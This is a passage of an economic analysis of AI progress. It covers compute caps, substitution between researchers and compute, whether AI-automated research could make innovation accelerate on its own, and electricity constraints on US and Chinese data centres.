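A more direct approach is to look up how much compute researchers used to make their discoveries. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, did this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

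Most of the innovations took little computation to develop. The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 chip at full speed could do the same work in eleven hours. Half of the 36 innovations took about 10^21 operations or fewer, which would take the H100 less than two weeks.

Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to develop. Several of these are ways to spread a training run over many chips without changing its result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. The researchers did need a lot of hardware for a short time, in one case the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

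Barnett then asked how many of the innovations could have been developed under a cap on compute. Either a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware.

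Innovations differ in value, which a simple count ignores. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits most of the gains to two changes. The Transformer took far less compute than the GPT-2 limit, while the better rule for dividing compute between model size and text took about 10^23 operations, far above the limit. The Transformer was by far the more valuable, so a cap would still have allowed the biggest single gain. But the evidence for its full value came later, from much larger training runs that the cap would have prevented.

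The published experiments are also a small part of the work. The innovation in the catalogue that used the most compute, a way of training models to predict several words at once, took 3.85 × 10^23 operations. At the rental prices and chip utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, that would cost between $0.5 million and $2 million. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final training runs. Some of that money paid for synthetic data and unreleased models, but a lot of it must have gone on testing ideas that failed and checking the successful ones at scale. Barnett acknowledges that his figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later validation. He also thinks that researchers under a cap would have found ways to run their tests with less compute, which would make the caps less effective than his count suggests.

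His caps test whether a project is possible with a given amount of compute, while the Jones law concerns how many projects a country can pursue at once. A country with a seventh of its rival's chips could have run any experiment in the catalogue, but it might have made the discoveries later because it could try fewer ideas in a year. The catalogue is therefore evidence against the idea that a chip shortage stops innovation, but it provides little information about λ.

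Excluding innovations that needed negligible computing power, the operations used per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), and hardware capacity grew 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more money as well as buying better chips. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 operations and about a thousand H100s, which would strain a university or start-up but not a country with hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

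### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

A country short of chips might compensate by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Whether this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. The usual formula for research effort is

effort = (γ × E^p + (1 − γ) × L^p)^(1/p), with p = 1 − 1/σ

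where L is the number of researchers and γ is the weight on compute. The formula isn't defined at σ = 1, where effort becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ) instead. If σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, compute sets a ceiling on effort that no number of researchers can lift. At σ = 0 the two work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries.

The table applies the formula to a country with a seventh of its rival's experimental compute. It shows how many researchers the country needs for each one its rival has, in order to match the rival's research effort. The calculation assumes that compute and researchers have equal weight in the rival's mix.

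| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Researchers needed, relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 7 times |
| 0.83 | 25 times |
| Below 0.74 | No number is enough |

Small differences around 1 therefore matter a great deal. The value of 0.83 comes from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025), which shows that at this value even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold.

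Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies bought. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If researchers and compute are easy to swap, companies should have responded by buying a lot more compute per employee. The equation they fitted was

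ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. This corresponds to the first row of the table and is favorable for a country with many researchers and few chips.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. An experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about a very large one, so as the leading models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. In this version researchers need a certain number of near-frontier experiments, N, and not a certain amount of compute:

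N = x × E / T

T is the compute used to train the leading model. The factor x allows for what researchers learn from smaller tests. If a test a thousandth of the size is good enough, x is 1,000. The equation to fit gains a term:

ln(E / L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln T

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate would put the follower in the last row of the table.

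### Why the two estimates disagree

The difference comes from what counts as the price of an experiment. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same, and the leading training run becomes ten times as big. A unit of compute then costs half as much, but an experiment at a fixed fraction of the leading model's size costs five times as much. Companies respond by spending a larger share of their research budgets on compute.

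They made the same purchases in both versions. In the first, they shifted their spending towards the input that became cheaper, which suggests that it easily replaces the other. In the second, they shifted it towards the input that became more expensive, which makes sense only if they could not do without that input.

The data cannot settle the matter, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they point out, this makes N constant throughout the data. The research compute figures are just T divided by three, so they add no information once the equation includes T, and the estimate of σ depends on how staff numbers changed. The second equation fits the data almost perfectly, but much of that fit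 is built in.

A wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the ratio had stayed constant, because only changes in it matter. Nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year implies that research cost about nine times as much as final training runs, not a third as much, although the two sources may divide spending between research and training differently.

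The second result is also hard to reconcile with history. If σ were near zero and the number of near-frontier experiments had not changed, hiring would soon have stopped adding to research effort. Progress should then have slowed as ideas got harder to find, but there is little sign that it did. Either the number of experiments rose or σ is higher than the estimate.

The first result is less certain than it looks. With data only from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.7, so a value below 1 is quite possible. With a different method of calculating compute prices, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, but 0.89 is below the important threshold of 1, and it would change the table's figure from 2.4 times as many researchers to about 13 times as many.

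The choice of version may matter more for national competition than the value of σ. If experiments must grow with the leading model to be useful, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute for both experiments and training can run as many experiments at its own scale as the leader can at its scale. Its shortage of chips wouldn't slow its search for methods suited to its own models, and the factor of 2.6 would disappear. But if it wanted methods for models as big as the leader's, it could run only a seventh as many experiments as the leader, and with σ near zero its larger staff would help little.

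### The experiment that would decide

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and measure how much progress each team makes. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the company data, in which prices, budgets and model sizes all changed together. If doubling a team brings a smaller percentage gain when compute is scarce than when it is plentiful, σ is below 1, and if the gain is larger, σ is above 1.

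That design would measure σ at one model size. To choose between the two versions, the companies would also have to vary the size of the model they are trying to improve. Some teams would look for improvements to a small model and others, with the same staff and compute, to a much larger one. If both made equal progress, raw compute would be the right input. If the second group fell behind unless its compute grew in proportion to the model, the right input would be near-frontier experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest a related test: measuring how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A high success rate would mean a large x, and a country with few chips could do most of its research on small models.

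This experiment would be expensive, because checking whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale. Only a few companies can afford one, and they have little reason to publish the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest making the experiment cheaper by using AI systems in place of human teams. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they said that neither would help much alone but that both together would, that would suggest a low σ, though the survey would only measure their opinions.

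## When does AI-led research make innovation speed itself up?

AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and propose changes to training. A better method produces a better model, which may help find the next method. This loop can make innovation faster without causing self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in chips or human researchers. For that to happen, the loop has to more than make up for ideas getting harder to find as methods improve.

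### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition from elasticities. In the Jones law, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency A changes the flow of improvements by (1 − β)%. This is the direct loop from old methods to new ones, and the research loop comes on top of it. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of the two loops add up:

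total = (1 − β) + (elasticity of capability to A) × (elasticity of the flow to capability)

If the total is above 1, a 1% increase in A raises the flow by more than 1%, so the growth rate of A rises. If the total is below 1, the growth rate falls as methods improve.

Suppose β is 0.6, which makes the direct loop 0.4. A 1% improvement in methods makes AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable raises the flow of improvements by 0.8%. The research loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the total is 0.8, so progress slows down even though AI does useful research. If AI became better at research, so that the 0.8 rose to 1.4, the research loop would be 0.7, the total would be 1.1 and progress would speed up.

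The table shows how long A takes to double in each case, with chips and staff held constant. The first doubling always takes eight months, and each later one takes 2^(1 − total) times as long as the one before.

| Research loop | Total | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI researchers) | 0.4 | 8 months | 42 months | 28 years |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
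| 0.7 | 1.1 | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |

A loop too weak for self-sustaining acceleration still makes a very large difference, as the middle row shows. In the bottom row, doubling times shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite after about ten years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the elasticities would have to change before then.

Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change, and think the likely result is a growth spurt. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, the run would still need half the original compute, so A could only double. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program runs chips at 50% of their full speed, better code can at most double that speed.

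They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs. The weakness in design could matter a lot, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains up to 2023 to one new design and one new rule for dividing compute.

### Is the loop strong enough today?

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

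(λ/β) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better methods) > 1

They take λ/β to be about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the natural logarithm of effective compute by one adds about 6.5 points to the score, so the last factor is about 6.5. For innovation to speed itself up, the middle factor must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

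Gaining one more point on the index requires methods that are about 15% better, and finding them takes about 15% more research effort. If the extra point then raises research effort by more than 15%, innovation speeds itself up. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

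ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% a point

The loop then has 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56 of the strength it needs.

The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and measures the productivity of engineers, who are only one input to research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. This all suggests the true average is below 9%.

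But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the first eight points added only 3% each, the last eight must have added 14% each to reach a fourfold gain, which is almost the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%, because it assumes that λ/β is 1. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guessed, rather than threefold, λ/β is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If research effort is growing fivefold rather than threefold, the threshold rises to 23%. Fivefold growth is possible, given that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

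Spending gives another way to estimate the middle factor. A company can get more work from AI by running more copies or by using a more capable model. Old estimates of this trade-off imply that a one-point gain in capability adds as much work as running about 15% to 30% more copies. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, each point increases research effort by that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For the increase to reach 15%, that share would have to be at least half. No company publishes it.

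### Why more copies are not enough

The trade-off between copies and capability assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible in AI research, where it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo the researcher who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore separates two kinds of progress:

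- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. If AI gets better at a task it could already do, that counts as efficiency.

Research depends on all of its tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, the tasks that only humans can do limit research progress. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.61), automating half the tasks can raise research capacity by at most a factor of six, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% raises that limit to a factor of about 370.

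Increasing the range of tasks AI can do is also not enough on its own to make innovation speed itself up, because a fixed stock of chips can run only so many AI researchers, and giving them more kinds of work spreads them more thinly. If the chips supply as much labour as the human staff, total research capacity can at most double, however many tasks AI can do.

Tadepalli turns this into two ratios, both of which must be above 1. The efficiency ratio is

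growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both growth rates are in natural logarithms per year. The 0.92 rate equals a 2.5-fold gain a year and combines the fall in the cost of running open models with three estimates from training. The 0.86 rate is the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year.

The capability ratio is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better methods. He then uses the human completion times of 96 tasks in METR's test suite to estimate how much work lies in longer tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs humans. Together, these figures give a ratio of 3.45.

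| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Above 1 in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency ratio | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability ratio | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Each of the 200,000 simulations draws every input at random from its range of published values. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, because the ranges only reflect how much the available estimates disagree. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the weaker of the two, which holds in 80% of the draws. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

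The high capability ratio depends on METR's test suite, which is meant to measure AI and isn't a record of how researchers at an AI company spend their time. If very long tasks make up more of real research than of the suite, each doubling of the time horizon automates less of that research.

Tadepalli also leaves experimental compute out of the model, so research inputs grow only as fast as staff. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, which include compute, input growth is about 1.15 instead of 0.86. Using 1.15 lowers the efficiency ratio to 0.80 and the capability ratio to 2.6, so the efficiency condition fails at the central estimate.

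Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, though it looks more favourable to acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model adds to research now, when humans still do much of it. Tadepalli's conditions concern the long run, as the share of tasks that need humans shrinks towards zero. The loop could therefore become strong enough for acceleration later even if it is too weak today.

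### Other models of the loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) start from the point where AI can already do all the research. The capability condition then no longer applies, because no human tasks are left to automate. Something like the efficiency condition remains, so innovation accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Tadepalli reports their range for the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort as 1 to 4, which makes acceleration likely once research is fully automated. Other estimates in his comparison are lower, at 1.2 for computer vision and 0.83 for computer chess.

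The AI Futures Model, a December 2025 forecasting model, separates coding from research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Automating coding helps at first, but then compute for experiments becomes scarce. In the long run, acceleration depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case it doesn't, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the last if only taste is improving. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Tadepalli's model would leave out much of this effect, because it represents taste beyond the human level only as an efficiency gain on one task.

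The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, some of them intuitive guesses. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, changing just one of them could move the date when AI can do all the coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler version has eight parameters. Its central equation is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency (the same idea as A), L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so if AI automates half the work, the human staff achieve as much as a staff twice the size. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1 but never reaches it.

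The exponent α is small, around 0.2 in the middle of METR's range. Automating 99% of the work multiplies effective labour by 100 but speeds up research only 2.5-fold (100^0.2). The loop through automation adds at most α × v to the total elasticity, where v measures how quickly automation responds to effective compute. Even with the most favourable values in METR's ranges (α = 0.35, v = 0.67 and β = 0.3), the total is

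0.7 + 0.35 × 0.67 = 0.93

Progress would slow down in all of METR's simulations if chips and human staff stayed fixed. But both keep growing, so the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations have research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035.

A country can gain enormously from AI-led research even if the loops add up to only 0.9, as long as it keeps adding chips. If they add up to more than 1, its innovation can accelerate even under an embargo that stops its supply of new chips, at least until some other limit takes effect.

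### What AI does in the laboratories now

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers 378 categories of work, weighted by the staff time spent on each. Tadepalli could not use it in his calibration because Anthropic did not publish the list of tasks or the separate ratings.

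If "led" meant fully automated, a 26% share would raise effective labour 1.35-fold (1 / 0.74) under METR's formula. In Tadepalli's model, the same share would limit the gain in research capacity to about 2.2-fold, even with unlimited AI labour. Neither figure is very reliable, because humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, which lowers the true gain, and Claude also helps with work that humans lead, which raises it.

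METR studied how AI assistance has affected Anthropic's pace of development. Over 11 weeks, METR staff reviewed internal data on models, compute and employees, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and that a faster build-up of training compute is not the reason. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

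The estimate of twice the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

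A doubled pace shows that the loop exists, but not that the total is above 1, because AI assistance of constant quality would raise the pace once and leave it there. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This speedup came before AI could do much research by itself and roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Detecting self-sustaining acceleration would require showing that the pace still rises after subtracting the effects of more chips, more staff and one-off changes such as the rise of reasoning models.

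AI may be much less useful for inventing something new. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems doing research will make concrete gains that benchmarks capture but remain weaker at major breakthroughs. The test results that AI companies publish with their models are mixed. AI generally beats humans given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but it solves few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study that examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

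Another example is a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in labour when human programmers do the work. AI agents find their first improvements more cheaply, but find few more after the first few thousand dollars of spending.

These results could be consistent with each other. AI may already do a lot of the coding, testing and tuning that takes up most of a researcher's time, which would be enough to double the pace on well-defined tasks, while contributing little to the rare ideas behind most past progress. In that case, the present acceleration could end when the easier improvements run out.

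Some evidence also suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI cannot yet design its successor without humans and may never do so, but could do so sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

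### How a steady lead becomes a growing one

Suppose two countries have the same chips, staff and elasticities, and no ideas pass between them. The leader is eight months ahead, which initially equals one doubling of A. The table shows how many times better the leader's methods are, using the totals from the earlier example and a case where the total is exactly 1.

| Total of the loops | At the start | After five years | After eight years |
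|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 2 | 4.2 | 65 |

Throughout the table, both countries follow the same path, with the follower eight months behind. When progress slows, eight months of it adds less and less, so the follower's methods become nearly as good as the leader's, but when progress speeds up, the same eight months contain several doublings. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that, for companies and states, rapid acceleration could turn a small gap in technical skill into a large gap in power.

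A lead measured in months can therefore be misleading. An eight-month US lead over China is a shrinking advantage in the first row and an overwhelming one in the last. But the 65-fold gap depends on the acceleration continuing for eight years. If the acceleration is only temporary, the follower reaches the limit eight months after the leader and closes the gap.

If the follower also has fewer chips, the research loop makes the shortage more harmful even when the total is below 1. Without AI researchers, a follower with a steady seventh of the leader's experimental compute ended up with methods 2.6 times worse, when λ was 0.5 and β was 1. If w is the strength of the research loop, the formula becomes

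leader's A / follower's A = 7^(λ / (β − w))

The gap in methods levels off at a factor of 7 when w is 0.5 and at a factor of 49 when w is 0.75. Once w reaches β, the total reaches 1 and the gap never levels off. A higher w also makes methods improve faster in both countries, so the follower's long-run lag is still 1.6 years for any w below β.

The formula probably understates the leader's advantage, because it gives the two countries' AI researchers the same abilities if their methods are equally good. A country with seven times the chips could also train more capable AI researchers with the same methods, and run more of them.

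## How does electricity limit innovation, and do efficient methods ease the limit?

Chips can do research only if they have electricity. A country can buy chips faster than it can build power stations and grid connections, so a model should count the chips in use, which may be fewer than the chips owned:

chips in use = the smaller of (chips owned) and P / (w × PUE)

- P is the power available to the data centre.
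- w is the power each chip needs, including its share of the server around it.
- PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Cooling takes much of the difference. At a PUE of 1.5, every watt of computing needs another half a watt elsewhere in the building.

The amount of computing a country can do is limited by either its chips or the power to run them, whichever is in shorter supply. That input is called the binding constraint. Power is the binding constraint when the country has more chips than it can run.

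### A one-gigawatt site

Take a site with one gigawatt of power (1,000,000 kW), filled with Nvidia H100s. Each H100 has a power rating of 700 watts, according to *Power, Cooling & Energy*, a chapter of an online guide to AI hardware. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rating by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other overheads, which makes 1.75 kW a chip. That figure is w × PUE. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), give an average PUE of 1.13 for the huge data centres that the largest technology companies run. This puts w at about 1.55 kW, so the site can run

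1,000,000 / (1.55 × 1.13) ≈ 571,000 chips

*Power, Cooling & Energy* allows less for overheads, and its total of 1.5 kW a chip would raise the number to about 667,000.

If the owner has 800,000 chips, about 229,000 of them sit idle, and any more it buys would sit idle too. But a method that halves the compute needed for a given result still doubles the site's effective compute, because each running chip achieves twice as much without drawing more power.

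The owner can also get more physical compute out of the same gigawatt. PUE cannot fall below 1, so even perfect cooling would make room for only 13% more chips. Newer chips offer larger gains. Spencer and Singh report that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade.

### What a power limit does to research

Experiments draw on the same power supply as training and serving customers, so a fixed supply also limits experimental compute (E). If a country keeps replacing its chips and gets 35% more computing from each watt every year, E grows 1.35-fold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold. With λ/β at 0.5, the Jones law then implies that methods improve 1.16-fold a year in the long run (the square root of 1.35), compared with 1.8-fold if E grew as fast as the world's chip stock. Effective compute grows about 1.6-fold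 a year instead of sixfold.

A power limit is therefore less severe than a complete halt in chip supplies, which would stop E from growing. The two shortages also call for different responses. A country short of power can pay extra for efficient chips, while a country short of chips but rich in power can keep older, less efficient chips running.

### Electricity in the United States and China

China has far more generating capacity than the United States, about 3,900 GW compared with about 1,500 GW, according to fincom's *Power Divide*. The Chinese total includes 543 GW added in 2025. It fits the IEA figures cited in the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) of about 3,400 GW installed and 370 GW added in 2024. Capacity somewhat exaggerates China's advantage, because solar and wind farms produce well below their maximum most of the time. China uses about twice as much electricity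 as the United States, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*.

The United States leads in electricity for data centres. The table combines the IEA's figures, which cover all types of data centres, with projections by the research firm BNEF, as reported by ArcaMax.

| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | about 1,500 GW | about 3,900 GW | fincom |
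| Data-centre capacity, 2025 | 52 GW | 28 GW | Spencer and Singh |
| Data-centre capacity, 2030 (projected) | 100 GW | 67 GW | Spencer and Singh |
| Data-centre electricity, 2025 | 224 TWh | 117 TWh | Spencer and Singh |
| Data-centre electricity, 2030 (projected) | 426 TWh | 277 TWh | Spencer and Singh |
| Average PUE, 2025 | 1.30 | 1.47 | Spencer and Singh |
| Data centres' share of growth in electricity demand, 2024–2030 | 38% | 6% | ArcaMax |

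The Chinese data are less reliable. The IEA puts China's data-centre electricity use in 2024 at 102 TWh, while Americans for Responsible Innovation cites 140 TWh. Our World in Data notes that some sources include cryptocurrency mining in their totals, but the IEA does not.

Data centres strain the American power system more than China's because other demand for electricity there was barely growing. American electricity demand rose 2% in 2025, more than three times the average rate of the previous decade, and data centres accounted for about half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. China is used to much faster growth. David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, told Fortune (2025) that China's demand grows every year by more than Germany's annual consumption.

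### How long new power takes

Spencer and Singh report lead times of two to three years for transformers and around five years for gas turbines. In many places a grid connection takes five to ten years. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that developers wait up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. By contrast, a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. Clancy and Naugle built this mismatch in delays into their diagram.

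Queues for grid connections overstate real demand, because many of the projects in them will never go ahead. In Texas, requests from data centres and other large users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, though the state's electricity demand has never exceeded 85 GW.

Regulation adds to the delays in the United States. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* also cites supply chains and President Trump's opposition to renewable energy, which has led to cancelled and delayed projects. Local opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth about $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

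Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators. Spencer and Singh estimate that on-site gas capacity must exceed the data centre's demand by 30–70%, so a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of capacity. They expect data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. They doubt that on-site generation will be faster than the grid on a large scale, because turbines are scarce too.

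### Which constraint binds in which country

In China, access to chips limits AI more than electricity does. American data centres use about twice as much electricity as Chinese ones, but the leading American companies own about fourteen times as much AI compute as Chinese companies do. The comparison is rough, since both electricity totals include ordinary computing and some American-owned chips are abroad, but a lack of electricity could hardly explain so large a gap. DeepSeek itself has described its limited access to chips as a significant impediment, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. The Chinese government is also worried about an excess of data centres rather than a lack of electricity. Senior officials have warned against overbuilding, and developers have cancelled many projects. By contrast, Weijin Research argues, in an article translated by ruima (2025), that both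 countries' computing ambitions now depend on power, though it sees the two countries as facing very different problems.

The dispute is sharper for the United States. CSIS argues that electricity is the limiting factor, because the largest cloud companies cannot get enough of it to run the chips they already own. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) agrees that energy is the bottleneck but argues that the country has enough electricity and struggles to deliver it to data centers. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* also emphasizes delivery.

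Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, thinks American supply will probably keep up, because electricity is cheap compared with chips. A rough calculation supports this cost comparison. Spencer and Singh put the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, so a one-gigawatt site costs about $45 billion, or $9 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity to run the site at full power costs about $0.9 billion a year. Doubling the price of power would add only about 9% to the combined annual cost. Owners can therefore afford expensive power, which would cost them far less than leaving the chips idle for a year, but paying more cannot always shorten a seven-year wait for it.

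Ostrovsky also points out that the grid has spare capacity outside the hours of peak demand. If data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down during peak hours, they could free up 76 GW. Developers are not already doing this, which suggests that it is difficult.

Chips are scarce in America too. The advanced memory that AI chips need has been in short supply since late 2025, and Spencer and Singh expect the shortage to last until at least late 2027. Until then, memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide. Most plausibly, power limits particular American sites and companies, while chip supply limits the total. Power could become the tighter limit once new memory factories open, since many waits for grid connections will outlast the shortage.

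A national model can easily miss local shortages. Suppose one company has chips that need 1 GW but only 0.5 GW of power, while another has 1 GW of power but chips that need only 0.5 GW. Applied to the national totals, the formula gives 1.5 GW of running chips, but the true figure is 1 GW unless the companies can trade. It is also hard to tell from the data whether chips or power is the limit, because companies try to order the two together so that neither sits idle.

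Forecasts of data centres' electricity use differ enough to change how fast methods would be expected to improve. Spencer and Singh expect the electricity used by AI-focused data centres worldwide to slightly more than triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 1.25-fold a year. With 35% more computing per watt each year, compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and methods would improve 1.3-fold a year if λ/β is 0.5. Ostrovsky reports that data centres' power requirements have been doubling every year. If that continued, compute would grow 2.7-fold a year and methods would improve 1.6-fold, under the same assumptions. He extrapolates that American AI data centres alone would need 100 GW by 2030, as much as the IEA projects for all American data centres.

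### The rebound effect

If half the compute will do for a given task, half the electricity will do as well. Whether total electricity use falls depends on how much more AI work people want once it is cheaper. The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage rise in demand when the price falls by 1%. If the price of AI work falls in proportion to the compute it needs, then

price ∝ 1/A

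work demanded ∝ price^(−ε) = A^ε

energy use = work × energy per unit of work ∝ A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε−1)

| Price elasticity (ε) | Work demanded after A doubles | Energy use after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 29% lower |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 41% higher |

The rebound effect is the increase in demand that offsets some or all of the saving. When ε is above 1, the increase exceeds the saving, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

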